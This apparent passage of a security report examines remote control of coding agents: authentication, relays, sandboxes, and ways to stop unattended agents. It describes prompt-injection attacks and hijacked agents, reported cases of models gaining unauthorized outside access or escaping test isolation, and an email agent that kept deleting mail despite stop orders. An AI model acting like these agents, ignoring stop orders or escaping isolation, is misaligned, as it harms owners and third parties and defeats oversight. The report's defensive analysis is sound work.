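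The extra rule gives little protection against another program on the laptop if the owner hasn't set a token. The program can't switch the agent to YOLO, but it can send the agent a prompt, and when the agent asks for permission, the first client to answer decides. Qwen later wrote that in the default setup, any local process that can reach the server can use all of its functions, including running code. An owner who shares the computer can require the token on loopback too.

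Web pages are another local danger because the browser also runs on the laptop, so a malicious site can try to send requests to a loopback port. In a DNS rebinding attack, the site first loads from its own server and then changes its address record to point at the visitor's machine, so the browser treats the agent's server as part of the site. Qwen Code defends against this on loopback by checking the name each request was addressed to, and it rejects requests from other websites' pages. When it listens on other addresses, it drops the name check and leaves encryption to the owner, and Qwen describes the token as the only authentication.

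Kimi Code's server started out less secure. Anything that could reach its port could direct the agent, read files and open terminals without authenticating, according to *feat(server): add bearer-token auth and safe host exposure* (sailist, 2026), a code change proposed in June. Under the proposal, the server would create a new token each time it started and classify listening addresses as loopback, local network or public. Beyond loopback, it would require a password and, unless the owner explicitly waived it, encryption. It would also slow down repeated authentication failures and, by default, disable terminals and the command to shut the server down.

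Disabling terminals goes further than authentication because it restricts even users who have logged in. But the gain is modest if the agent remains available. A remote user who can't open a terminal can ask the agent to run a command, and in approval-free mode the agent will run it.

The product that Moonshot AI documented in late 2026 includes only part of this design. It puts the token in the fragment, and it limits failed logins once the owner sets a password. Moonshot AI now recommends a password for use on a local network rather than requiring one, and the links for other devices are unencrypted. The owner can turn off all authentication with a flag whose name starts with "dangerous". Moonshot AI warns that anyone who can reach the port then controls the sessions, the files and the shell.

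OpenClaw is the strictest of the three on loopback. Its Gateway requires authentication by default, and the setup program generates a token even for an owner who will only connect from the same computer. An owner can turn off authentication on loopback, but the setup program doesn't offer this option. The Gateway fails to start if it is set to listen anywhere else without authentication.

OpenClaw also requires each new device to pair with the Gateway. A browser creates its own key pair and proves its identity by signing with the private key, which never leaves the browser. Devices on the same computer as the Gateway normally pair automatically, while those on the local network need approval. A thief who copies only the shared token therefore can't simply open the control page on a new device. But OpenClaw's separate web interface for other programs accepts the token alone.

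All these start-up rules can miss an exposed channel, because the software checks the address it listens on, not who can reach that address. A tunnel, for example, is a program on the laptop that forwards a public web address to a loopback port. Localtonet (2026), which sells such tunnels, warns Qwen Code users never to point one at a server that has no token. Qwen Code would start anyway, because it would still be listening on a loopback address. Its check on the requested name should reject the tunnel's public address, but some tunnels can rewrite the name. OpenClaw looks for the headers that proxies usually add to forwarded requests and doesn't treat requests with those headers as local.

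### Claude Code's relay and Trusted Devices

A vendor relay avoids most mistakes with addresses because the laptop never listens for outside connections. In Claude Code, the developer can't accidentally leave a port open or forget to set a token. Anthropic uses several short-lived credentials for the connection, each with its own purpose and expiry time, so someone who copies one gets only a small part of the access for a short time. The long-lived tokens that Anthropic issues for scripts can request model output but can't open a remote session.

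The Trusted Devices setting, which is off by default, checks the device as well as the user's account. Each phone, browser or desktop app enrolls its own credential, which it can do only shortly after a full sign-in. If the last sign-in was more than 18 hours ago, the user must confirm their presence with a face scan, fingerprint or passkey, or sign in again. Anthropic stores the device's public key but no biometric data.

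An intruder who has stolen the cookie that keeps a browser signed in should fail this check, because the cookie doesn't provide an enrolled device or a fresh sign-in. An intruder who can complete a full sign-in could presumably enroll their own device. Someone who picks up the developer's unlocked phone may not face any check, since an enrolled device with a recent sign-in shows no prompts. The owner can remove a lost phone from a list, which immediately revokes its credential and leaves the other devices connected.

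When an organization first turns the setting on, sessions already running continue without the device check until they end, so an administrator responding to a suspected theft also has to stop those sessions.

Kimi Code has an experimental relay too. According to Moonshot AI's *Remote Control*, the remote device must sign in to the same Kimi account as the laptop. The link identifies the laptop but doesn't contain a token, so a stranger who finds it still needs access to the account. The relay works only while the local server stays on loopback, and the owner can't combine it with the flag that turns off authentication. This last rule prevents one dangerous combination but doesn't restrict approval-free mode.

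The drawback of a relay is that an intruder in the operator's systems might be able to reach many customers' agents at once. Happier, which makes an independent relay for coding agents, says it encrypts transcripts on the user's device so that the relay can't read them. It also lets users run the relay themselves.

### What Redis and Elasticsearch did

Database makers adopted similar rules a decade earlier. Redis, a fast database that many web services use, was designed for trusted networks, but people put it on the internet without a password. Version 3.2, released in 2016, added a protected mode. If the owner has set neither a password nor an address to listen on, Redis still serves programs on the same computer but sends everyone else an error message that explains how to configure it. This rule is easier to live with than a refusal to start because it doesn't interrupt the owner's own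 work.

The protection lasts only as long as nobody turns it off for convenience. The official Redis package for Docker, a widely used container system, disables protected mode so that other containers can connect. OpenClaw solves the same problem by listening on every address by default inside a container while still requiring authentication.

Elasticsearch, a search engine that companies run on their own servers, introduced bootstrap checks in version 5.0, also in 2016. These checks examine settings such as memory limits and the number of files the program may open. If the server uses only loopback, which other machines can't reach, a failed check produces a warning. Once the owner configures the server to communicate with other machines, the same failure prevents it from starting. Elasticsearch uses exposure as a sign that the server is in serious use.

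However, none of the original checks required a password, because login was then part of a paid add-on. Elastic, which makes the product, made basic security free in 2019 and turned it on by default in version 8.0, in 2022. For six years, an owner could pass every check and still put an open database on the internet.

Elasticsearch is nonetheless a useful model for an autonomy interlock. It applies stricter rules to settings unrelated to login when other machines can connect to it. An agent could run the same kind of check on its approval mode.

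### Do products guard the channel more than the autonomy level?

Most of the products examined so far do. The table compares six of them.

| | What the channel requires | What a remote user can do about approvals |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen Code** (0.17.0) | A token beyond loopback, or the server won't start | Change the approval mode with the token |
| **OpenClaw** (late 2026) | Authentication beyond loopback, or the Gateway won't start | Change the configuration with the shared token |
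| **Kimi Code** (late 2026) | A token, or the owner's account on the relay | Answer prompts |
| **HAPI** (2026) | A token | Switch to "yolo" with the token |
| **Claude Code** (September–November 2026) | The owner's account, plus an optional device check | Answer prompts, but not select Auto or Bypass |
| **Copilot CLI** (April–September 2026) | The owner's account | Answer prompts, but not use /allow-all |

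Smaller projects show the same tendency. PraisonAI stops with an error if the owner tries to open its gateway to other machines without a token. It also blocks exposing its web interface with the default login, "admin" and "admin", unless the owner sets an override that PraisonAI labels unsafe. Cloudex won't start on a non-loopback address without a token, and ToolRegistry requires one for remote access. Docker's example of its agent server listening on every address includes a token, but that doesn't show the software requires one.

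There are exceptions. The quick-start command in y-agent's *Web API* starts an agent server that listens on every network address by default, and the sample requests include no credential. Learn OpenCode, an independent tutorial for the coding agent OpenCode, shows how to open the agent to the local network and connect from a second machine, with no password in either command. Readers tend to copy such commands unchanged, so an unsafe example can spread even if the software has a password option.

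Only Claude Code and Copilot CLI limit autonomy because the user is remote, by capping what the phone can select. The pattern therefore holds in this small and unsystematic sample, but it's weak evidence that authentication is the better safeguard. A start-up check is easier to build because it only has to look at one address and one secret, while an autonomy interlock has to follow every connection and every change of mode, and it annoys paying customers. The two companies with caps also had strong sign-in already, and they evidently didn't regard it as a reason to let the phone do everything.

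Authentication has spread partly because it has become convenient. Qwen's *Release v0.23.2*, from later in 2026, adds a single command that starts the server for remote use, generates a token and shows a QR code for pairing the phone. Few people have a reason to avoid the safe method when it is also the quickest, but no one has found an equally easy way to reintroduce approvals.

### A stolen token carries the owner's full power

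The main objection to relying on authentication is that a thief with a copy of the owner's bearer token can choose any autonomy level the owner can, because the server can't tell them apart. In HAPI, one request containing the token and the word "yolo" removes the approval prompts immediately, without a restart.

OpenClaw's web interface for other programs gives any caller using the shared token the Gateway's full set of permission scopes, even if the request asks for less. OpenClaw calls this "effectively all-or-nothing operator access" and advises owners not to share the token with anyone they don't trust.

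With 2²⁵⁶ possible tokens, nobody will guess the right one, but that doesn't answer this objection, because nearly all the remaining danger comes from theft, malware, stolen accounts and server faults, such as the flaw that exposed OpenClaw tokens to attackers in early 2026. A longer token helps with none of these. In the made-up example, authentication reduced the yearly chance of a takeover to 1 in 10,000. If one developer in 500 leaks a token each year and attackers find and use half of those, the true chance is 1 in 1,000, and the advantage over keeping the approvals disappears.

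Defenders of this position can argue for securing the channel with better credentials. A private key that never leaves the phone is much harder to copy than a token in a link, and OpenClaw's device pairing and Anthropic's Trusted Devices both use one. Separate credentials for each device let the owner revoke one without affecting the others. Short expiry times help less because, although they stop a thief from returning next week, a single command can copy a project or install a back door within seconds.

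Another answer is to require a fresh identity check whenever someone raises the agent's autonomy level, as many servers do for commands that need root privileges. The phone could require a fingerprint before it switches the agent to approval-free mode, even if the developer signed in an hour ago. The developer would still choose the level, but a stolen session alone wouldn't be enough to raise it. Anthropic already has a fingerprint check but uses it to renew old sign-ins, and Qwen Code requires only the token it accepts for everything else. The check wouldn't protect an agent that the developer had already put in approval-free mode before going to bed. Protecting that agent would require a fingerprint before each new instruction, which would be tolerable for someone who sends two or three messages a night.

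Even perfect authentication checks only the orders that arrive through the control channel. Qwen warns that its agent runs under the user's own account with shell access, so prompt injection can reach the passwords and cloud credentials stored in that account, no matter who holds the token.

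## The case for isolating the agent instead

An agent that runs outside the developer's own account can't reach most of what that account holds. People who favor isolation would give it a disposable machine containing a copy of one project and little else, then let it act without asking. If an intruder takes over the control channel, or the agent obeys a malicious web page, the owner deletes the machine and starts another. Approval prompts and a private channel matter much less when there is little to steal or break.

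In *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, Alpert (2025) objects to agents that act without approval on everyday computers, because desktop operating systems only weakly separate programs. Alpert also admits to usually approving a command when an agent asks, so prompts may add little protection there.

Filtering what the agent reads isn't enough either. NVIDIA describes an attack on the agent in Cursor, a code editor. Cursor's guardrails blocked a command hidden in a GitHub issue, but the agent installed a malicious Python package from a proposed code change, and the package ran hidden code during installation. NVIDIA's researchers advise developers to assume that prompt injection will happen and to run fully autonomous agents in isolated virtual machines with limited outbound network access.

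Isolation reduces L, the loss from a successful attack, rather than the probability of one. The expected yearly loss is p × q × L. In the made-up figures used earlier, an unattended agent on an open channel has p = 1 in 100 and q near 1. If a takeover of the laptop costs $100,000, the expected loss is $1,000 a year. Strong authentication lowers p to 1 in 10,000 and the expected loss to $10 a year. A disposable machine on which a takeover costs $500 lowers the expected loss to $5 a year, even with the channel open. Isolation beats authentication in this example if it shrinks L more than 100-fold. It also limits the damage from prompt injection and the agent's own mistakes. But if someone copies an administrator's key for the company's servers onto the machine, L can return to $100,000 or more.

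Cloud agents already combine remote control with high autonomy. Cursor's *Security overview* describes agents that start from a web page, a Slack message or a linked issue. Each agent works in its own virtual machine in Cursor's cloud and runs terminal commands without asking for approval. When it finishes, it opens a draft pull request, a proposed change for a person to review before it joins the main code. According to Anthropic (2026), these agents create more than 30% of the pull requests that Cursor merges internally.

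Cursor argues that an unattended agent "can be tighter than a developer's laptop" if the owner limits what it may do and where it may send data, because most laptops can reach the whole internet and give programs broad powers. This is plausible, but Cursor's cloud agents also have full internet access by default.

### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

An operating-system sandbox lets particular programs run on the developer's own machine, under the developer's account, but blocks file or network access beyond set limits. Cursor added one on macOS because users were approving commands too broadly. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* gives the example of "find", which looks harmless because it searches for files but can also run another program on each file it finds. Inside the sandbox, commands run automatically without network access.

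Such a sandbox may cover only part of what the agent does. Claude Code's built-in version applies to shell commands. Anthropic's *How we approach security* notes that read-only commands can read beyond the project folder unless the owner adds rules to block this, so an agent that can't write outside the project may still be able to read private files elsewhere on the laptop.

A container gives the agent its own view of files, network connections and running programs. But the container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, which makes escape considerably harder. Cursor's cloud agents and Docker's sandboxes use microVMs, small virtual machines that start quickly. Docker gives the agent full administrative control inside the microVM.

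But a hijacker may not need to escape the virtual machine, because Docker by default shares the project folder with it and lets the agent change the folder. A hijacker could add a command to the project's test script, and the command would run under the developer's account when the developer ran the tests on the laptop in the morning. Docker's clone option gives the agent a private copy and makes the original read-only, but the developer still has to inspect the copy before running it.

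Docker's *Security model* describes two more openings. Some tool servers that agents use run outside the virtual machine, with the host's permissions. Sandboxes can also share a folder of instructions and scripts. If one sandbox can write to that folder, a hijacked agent in that sandbox can change what an agent in another sandbox later follows.

### Credentials, network access and repositories

The overnight job may need a database password, a package from the internet and permission to save its work, and a hijacker could use any of these.

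Docker keeps some credentials outside the virtual machine and has a proxy on the host supply them. A hijacker can't copy these credentials but can probably use them until the session ends. Cursor can hide a secret from the model by replacing it with a placeholder in the transcript and in command output. Commands can still read the secret as an environment variable, so a hijacked agent could send it to an outside server without displaying it. According to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*, anyone using the machine's terminal can also see it.

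Rented servers often have another source of credentials, an internal address that issues them to programs on the machine. An owner who puts an agent on a company server without copying any keys to it could easily overlook this address. Since version 2.1.257, Claude Code's classifier has blocked requests to it by default.

Network filters can stop a hijacked agent from sending data out, but their effectiveness depends on how narrowly they define the allowed destinations. Cursor lets customers restrict an agent to approved domains, but even the strictest setting leaves code-hosting services reachable because the agent has to fetch and save code. Those services host attackers' projects too, and a filter that checks only the domain can't block an attacker's repository while allowing the developer's. Cursor also warns customers not to approve a whole region of Amazon's file storage when the agent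 needs only one storage address there, because that would make other Amazon customers' storage in the region reachable.

The agent also needs write access to a repository to deliver its work. Cursor relies on a person to review the draft pull request before merging it. But Cursor's iPhone app can mark a draft as ready, merge it or turn on automatic merging. Someone who steals the developer's account could therefore have the agent write malicious code, then use the same app to merge it. A repository rule that requires approval from a second person would prevent this.

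### The overnight job on two machines

Suppose a hijacker takes control of the developer's agent overnight, while it is working on the failing tests in approval-free mode. The agent could be running on the laptop or in a disposable virtual machine with a copy of the project, a password for a test database, a short list of approved websites and permission to change one branch of one repository.

| What the hijacker could reach | On the laptop | In the disposable machine |
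|---|---|---|
| **Files** | Every project and document in the developer's account | One copy of one project |
| **Passwords and keys** | SSH keys, cloud logins and browser sessions stored in the account | The test database's password |
| **Code repositories** | Every repository the developer's keys can change | One branch of one repository |
| **Network** | The internet, and devices on the home or office network | The approved websites |
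| **Lasting access** | A back door that stays until someone finds it | None after deletion, except through code the agent has saved elsewhere |

After the laptop attack, the developer has to replace every key, check every repository and probably reinstall the operating system. If the attack hits an isolated machine instead, the developer only has to change one password, delete the machine and inspect one branch. The hijacker can read the project's source code in both cases, so isolation helps much less if the developer most needs to protect the code.

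The second column assumes that the hijacker controls only this agent, as with prompt injection. Someone who steals the developer's cloud account can also start new agents on other repositories and read old conversations, which Cursor keeps indefinitely by default. A virtual machine doesn't protect the account that creates virtual machines, so cloud agents still need strong authentication.

Calling the machines "disposable" can also be an overstatement. Cursor stores encrypted copies of each machine's disk so that agents can resume quickly. Its two security pages give different periods for keeping unused copies, 30 days and 90 days, and customers can't delete the copies on demand. A back door on a stored disk could return when the agent resumes.

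### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

Anthropic bases its isolation advice on the autonomy level. It requires no isolation for Manual or Auto mode, though it suggests a sandbox or container as an extra layer for Auto. Its documentation lists isolation as "Required" for fully unattended runs in Bypass mode, which can use a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's own sandbox runtime.

The software enforces little of this on an ordinary laptop account. The first time someone starts an interactive session with Bypass enabled, a dialog prompts them to accept responsibility for unchecked actions. Claude Code saves the answer and doesn't show the dialog again.

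Anthropic has more control over its own cloud sessions. Each one runs in a virtual machine with limited network access by default. A proxy keeps the user's real GitHub token outside the machine and gives the agent a narrower credential, and the agent can push changes only to its current branch. From a phone, the user can choose Accept edits, Plan or Auto for a cloud session, but the phone's menu doesn't include Auto for a session on the laptop. Anthropic therefore lets a remote user select more autonomy when the agent is isolated.

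Bypass isn't available in cloud sessions, even though they provide the kind of isolation Anthropic requires for it. Anthropic evidently treats isolation as a reason to permit Auto from a phone, but not to drop the classifier.

On a laptop, OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox by default. An owner can turn off the approval prompts and keep the sandbox, which is close to what supporters of isolation want. The "yolo" flag removes both. According to Codex's command-line help in 2025, it was only for environments with their own sandbox. As with Claude Code, the owner has to supply that environment.

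OpenAI's 2025 design for Codex cloud tasks ran each task in a separate container and disabled internet access while the agent worked, unless the user allowed it. This is stricter than Cursor's default, which is open internet access. OpenAI's design also removed stored secrets from the container after setup, before the agent started, so a hijacked agent had fewer credentials to steal. The agents ran commands without asking the user to approve each one, so OpenAI relied on the container, whereas Anthropic also uses a classifier.

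### Cursor applied its cloud rule to a home PC

Some jobs are hard to move to a disposable machine. Building iPhone apps requires a Mac, and some companies won't let their secrets leave their own systems. For such cases, Cursor's *Self-Hosted Machines* describes a setup in which Cursor's cloud does the planning, but commands and file edits run on the customer's hardware, which can be a personal laptop. In mid-2026, Cursor used the same setup for Remote Control, which lets people direct an agent on their computer from a phone.

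In July 2026, a user called ekerstein posted a bug report, *iOS Remote Control*, on Cursor's forum about using the feature with a home PC. The user had set Cursor to run only approved commands automatically and to ask about the rest, but no approval request ever appeared when they directed complex tasks from the phone.

Cursor's staff replied that remote-controlled agents ignored the list of approved commands and skipped Auto-review, Cursor's form of classifier review. These agents ran every command automatically, as they would under the "Run Everything" setting. Staff explained that Remote Control behaved this way because Cursor had built it on its cloud agents, which did the same. They said a change to make the agents follow the owner's setting, or at least show a clear warning, was "in our backlog".

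Running every command automatically is defensible in a virtual machine that holds one project. On a home PC, the same rule gives the agent access to the owner's files and any keys stored there. Cursor's network restrictions don't help, because they don't apply to customers' own machines, even when a company's administrators have locked the restrictions. Connecting a phone therefore raised the agent's autonomy above the level the owner had chosen at the keyboard, whereas an autonomy interlock would lower it.

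Users were unlikely to predict this. In *Cursor Mobile App for iOS*, another forum thread, a user who wanted to control a local agent was confused when Cursor offered to include unsaved changes "in the cloud agent". Staff explained that the phrase referred to the remote-controlled agent and acknowledged that it needed a better name.

The control channel could also include other companies' accounts. According to Cursor's *My Machines*, a Slack message or GitHub comment can start an agent on a named laptop if the sender's linked Cursor account owns that laptop. Someone who stole a developer's Slack account could probably instruct an agent on the developer's laptop without signing in to Cursor.

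Cursor later redesigned Remote Control. According to its changelog, the agent now stays on the owner's computer, the feature no longer requires cloud agents, and a phone can connect only after the owner approves a pairing request on the desktop. This is a stronger check on the channel, but Cursor also turned the feature on by default for everyone except Enterprise customers.

Cursor hasn't made clear whether remote-controlled agents now follow the owner's approval settings. The changelog entry doesn't mention them, and neither does the iPhone app's documentation, which still described the older design in October 2026. The reason staff gave for the agents ignoring the settings seems to no longer apply, so the new version may well follow them. An owner can check by using the phone to request a harmless command that isn't on the approved list.

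### Isolated machines that turned out to be online

Cursor's users at least knew that their agents were running on their own computers. In 2026, Anthropic ran models in test environments that it believed were offline, but some had internet access. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. An evaluation partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. The earliest incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

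The tests asked the models to break into computers, and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of released products. Anthropic thinks similar behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, so the incidents are weak evidence about how often a coding agent would cause harm. They are much better evidence that isolation can fail unnoticed, since two specialist organizations missed an open connection for months and a developer setting up a container is unlikely to check more carefully.

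Supporters of isolation can point to Anthropic's judgment that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. But Anthropic also calls secure infrastructure only one of several necessary layers. It tested Auto mode's classifier on the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that the classifier would have blocked two.

A correctly configured boundary can also fail. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

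Isolation also protects the owner better than it protects other people. A disposable machine with an open internet connection may contain nothing its owner would miss, but a hijacker can still use it to attack somebody else. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions online.

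Vendors could have the agent's software check for isolation before entering approval-free mode. The software could try to reach a website outside the approved list and look for common credential files, and it would not start if either attempt succeeded. Claude Code already looks for a recognized sandbox before it allows Bypass as root. A broader check would need to run again during the night, because a developer can add a key or connect the machine to a private network after the agent has started.

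## The case that unattended agents need a remote link

A container limits what an agent can damage, but a person still has to notice that something has gone wrong and stop the agent. An owner who is away from the machine needs a remote link to do that. People who hold this position think a blanket ban on remote control would disconnect the agents that most need watching. An agent in approval-free mode carries on when its owner walks away, whereas one that asks before each action soon halts.

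An administrator can already cut off remote access to a running Claude Code agent by accident. According to Anthropic, if an organization's policy stops allowing Remote Control while a phone is connected to an interactive session, Claude Code drops the connection but the session keeps running. If the developer had started that session in approval-free mode, gone out, and had no other way to connect, such as SSH, nobody could see or stop the agent until someone got back to the laptop.

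Barring remote links makes even less sense for agents that run on a vendor's servers. Users can't get to those machines in person, so every command to stop an agent has to be sent remotely.

How much a link helps depends on how fast the harm happens and how often the owner checks on the agent. Suppose an agent starts doing damage at a random moment during the eight hours its owner is out. Without a link, the damage continues for four hours on average before the owner returns. With a link, an owner who checks by phone every two hours cuts that to about one hour. But an agent can delete a folder or send out a set of keys in seconds, before anyone could stop it remotely.

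The link also does little for an owner who is asleep. An agent in approval-free mode rarely needs a decision, so it triggers few push notifications. An iPhone's Focus modes can also hold notifications back, and many people use one overnight. An alarm for unusual activity, such as a burst of deletions, would help this owner more than the link alone.

SynapseAI's *combine remote-control with –dangerously-skip-permissions* reproduces issue 31908 from Claude Code's GitHub page. In it, a user who runs Claude Code in a Docker sandbox asks to combine Remote Control with the flag that turns off approvals, so as to "monitor and control sandboxed agents" from the web or a phone. A strict autonomy interlock would block this setup even though the sandbox already limits the damage. A vendor could make an exception for recognized sandboxes, as Claude Code does for running Bypass as root.

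### Stop messages that didn't stop the agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of superintelligence alignment and safety research, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until told. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explained that the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation so that the model can still process it. The compaction dropped the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting email.

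According to Willison's description of the screenshot Yue posted, Yue asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm. Yue then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing delete commands. Yue couldn't stop it from the phone and ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that Yue stopped the agent there. The post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Fortune (2026).

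Yue was close enough to run to the machine, but someone on a train would not have been, so the incident is a good argument for a remote stop. It also shows that being able to message an agent doesn't guarantee being able to stop it. Yue's orders went into the conversation, as did the earlier instruction to wait, and neither worked. A dependable stop has to act on the software around the model, which can block the next command whatever text the model produces.

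In Claude Code's Auto mode, the classifier treats a user's instruction like "wait until I review before deploying" as a reason to block a deployment. But it rereads the conversation at each check, so Anthropic similarly warns that compaction can remove the instruction. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule. From a connected phone, the user can also stop an individual background task running on the laptop.

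### How people supervise agents in practice

The best data on supervision come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code use in late 2025 and early 2026. Among people who signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of interactive sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic infers that experienced users shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. It advises against rules that would require approval for every action, and suggests focusing instead on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. An owner who is out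 needs a remote link to do that.

The data only partly support this inference. Anthropic compared users by experience, so the two trends don't show that people interrupt more in the sessions they auto-approve. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input. The default settings at the time also steered beginners toward approving each action by hand.

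The median turn also lasted only about 45 seconds, and even at the January peak only about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Someone who interrupts a 45-second turn is probably sitting at the computer. The developer's overnight job is far longer than almost all of these turns, so the study is weak evidence about how anyone supervises an agent from another building.

Anthropic separately sampled 998,481 tool calls at random from agents that customers had built on its models. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified each call from its context and sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the true share with a person involved is probably lower. If so few actions are irreversible, a late stop can often still save most of the work. But at that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions overnight would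 take about eight irreversible ones.

Some products offer no documented way to intervene. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents, selected from 95 candidates by autonomy, impact and public availability. Twelve were chat applications, 13 business platforms and five browser agents. The researchers relied on public documents and demonstrations, with a cutoff of 31 December 2025, and ran no experiments on the products.

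They found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the customer could only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Two of the browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to intervene before the task ended. Five of the 30 agents offered a "watch mode" for following critical actions live.

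These counts measure only what is documented. Some agents with no documented stop may still have one, since only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments when the researchers asked for corrections. A documented stop may also fail when someone needs it.

### A link that can watch and stop but not instruct

A vendor could offer remote supervision without full remote control. From a phone, the user could watch the agent, stop it and lower its autonomy, but would need the keyboard to give it new instructions or raise its autonomy. An EU rule for autonomous mobile machinery limits remote supervisors in much the same way. The argument for this compromise is that these powers can be abused in different ways.

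| Power | What it gives an owner who is away | The worst a stranger could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | An end to a run that has gone wrong | Waste the night's work or leave a job half done |
| **Lower autonomy** | An agent that asks again before it acts | Stall the job at its next prompt |
| **Watch** | A view of what the agent is doing | Read source code and any passwords in the output |
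| **Approve** | A way to keep a cautious agent working | Let through a harmful action that the owner would have refused |
| **Instruct** | A way to correct the agent | Run almost anything the owner could, if approvals are off |
| **Raise autonomy** | A way to free a stalled job | Remove the remaining prompts |

A stranger who can only stop the agent usually causes no more than a delay, though a delay can do serious harm if the agent was halfway through moving a database or was watching for intruders. OSV's *GHSA-9p93-7j67-5pc2* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a flaw in OpenClaw's route for ending sessions remotely. OpenClaw let anyone with a valid bearer token use the administrator's stop, without checking whether the session was theirs. The flaw scored 7.1 out of 10, which counts as high, almost entirely because of the interruption it could cause, and the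 score includes no loss of confidential data.

Even so, stopping an agent is the safest command for a vendor to put behind a light identity check, and a strict check could cause delay in an emergency. With Anthropic's Trusted Devices switched on, a developer whose phone has died would have to sign in fully on a borrowed phone and enroll it before stopping the agent. A separate stop-only code, kept on paper, would be quicker, and a thief could use it only to stop the agent.

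Someone who can only watch an agent may still gain access to other systems. OpenClaw warns that permission to view other people's sessions exposes complete transcripts, including the output of the agent's tools. If that output contains a cloud password, the viewer can use it without sending the agent a message. Claude Code's classifier blocks the printing of live credentials into the transcript by default, but approval-free mode runs without the classifier. A vendor could reduce the risk by first showing only a summary, such as the time of the last action and the number of files changed, and requiring a fresh identity check before displaying the full transcript. This would make it harder for the owner to spot a subtle mistake at a glance.

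"Lowering autonomy" needs to be defined narrowly, because some switches, such as the one from Auto to Accept edits, also let the agent do more. The simplest rule would let the phone select only per-action approval. The phone couldn't answer the approval prompts under this compromise, so the agent would wait at its next significant action until morning. This is close to stopping the agent, except that it can finish reading and analysis first. If the user changes mode while the classifier is checking an action, Claude Code already discards the verdict if the new mode wouldn't have used the classifier for that action, and asks for approval instead.

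Under this compromise, the owner can stop the agent but not correct it. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% came from people who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Stopping the agent is enough for many in the second group but not for most in the first. A developer who sees at eleven in the evening that the agent has misread the task could only end the run and lose a night of work. Many would prefer a link that accepts the correction and then requires approval for whatever the agent does next.

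Two products separate watching from steering but don't let users grant someone permission only to stop the agent. In Warp, a terminal application that can publish a running Claude Code or Codex session to the web, anyone with the link can watch. Warp's *Remote Control* describes edit access as a single grant to send input, approve commands and redirect the agent. In OpenClaw, people with only read access can't stop a session. Those with the narrowest kind of write access can stop their own runs, but they can also send the agent messages and choose any permission mode short of full access.

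A vendor that adds such a right also has to enforce it on every route into the software. According to GitLab's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h* (2026), an OpenClaw client with permission to send messages but not to approve actions could approve them anyway by sending a chat command. OSV's *GHSA-4f8g-77mw-3rxc* (2026) describes another OpenClaw fault, which gave write access to some requests for read-only access.

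### When nobody answers or the link drops

An agent that needs an answer but can't get one may wait, treat the silence as a refusal, or go ahead. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lets the owner choose what happens when a command needs approval but no device is reachable to show the prompt. By default, OpenClaw blocks the command. The owner can instead allow commands on an approved list, or allow everything.

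Going ahead without an answer defeats the purpose of the approval prompt. Anyone who can cut the connection, or who waits until the phone's battery dies, gets the same result as if the user had approved. If the agent waits or treats silence as refusal, the attacker can only delay it.

In most cases, Claude Code keeps an ordinary permission prompt open until somebody answers it on the laptop or phone. When a script starts the run, nobody is there to answer, so in the default mode Claude Code denies any action that would need approval, unless the owner has set up a rule or program to approve it.

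Claude Code handles dangerous deletions differently in Auto and Bypass, where the owner expects the job to continue unattended. A prompt to delete the home directory, for example, has a two-minute countdown. If it runs out, Claude Code denies the command and suggests what the model could do instead. Pressing any key stops the countdown, so someone at the laptop can take longer to decide. After three of these prompts expire in a session, Claude Code denies further dangerous deletions immediately until the user sends a new message.

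Denial suits this case because the developer can run a legitimate deletion in the morning, whereas allowing a mistaken one would have destroyed years of files. Waiting would protect the files equally well but hold up the rest of the job for one command. The weakness is that a model often tries another approach after a refusal. This check covers the standard deletion commands "rm" and "rmdir", but Anthropic notes that other approved commands can delete the same folders.

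These rules apply only when there is a prompt to answer. An agent in approval-free mode produces almost no prompts, so it keeps going when the owner's phone loses its signal. An owner who sees the message "Remote Control disconnected" can't tell whether the agent has finished, is still working, or is out of control.

If the laptop loses its internet connection, the danger is smaller because Claude Code also needs the network to get the model's next step, though commands that have already started may keep running. An interactive session tries to reconnect for as long as the outage lasts, while a remote-control server stops trying and exits after about ten minutes. The worst case is a partial failure in which the owner can't reach the laptop but Claude Code can still get its next steps from the model.

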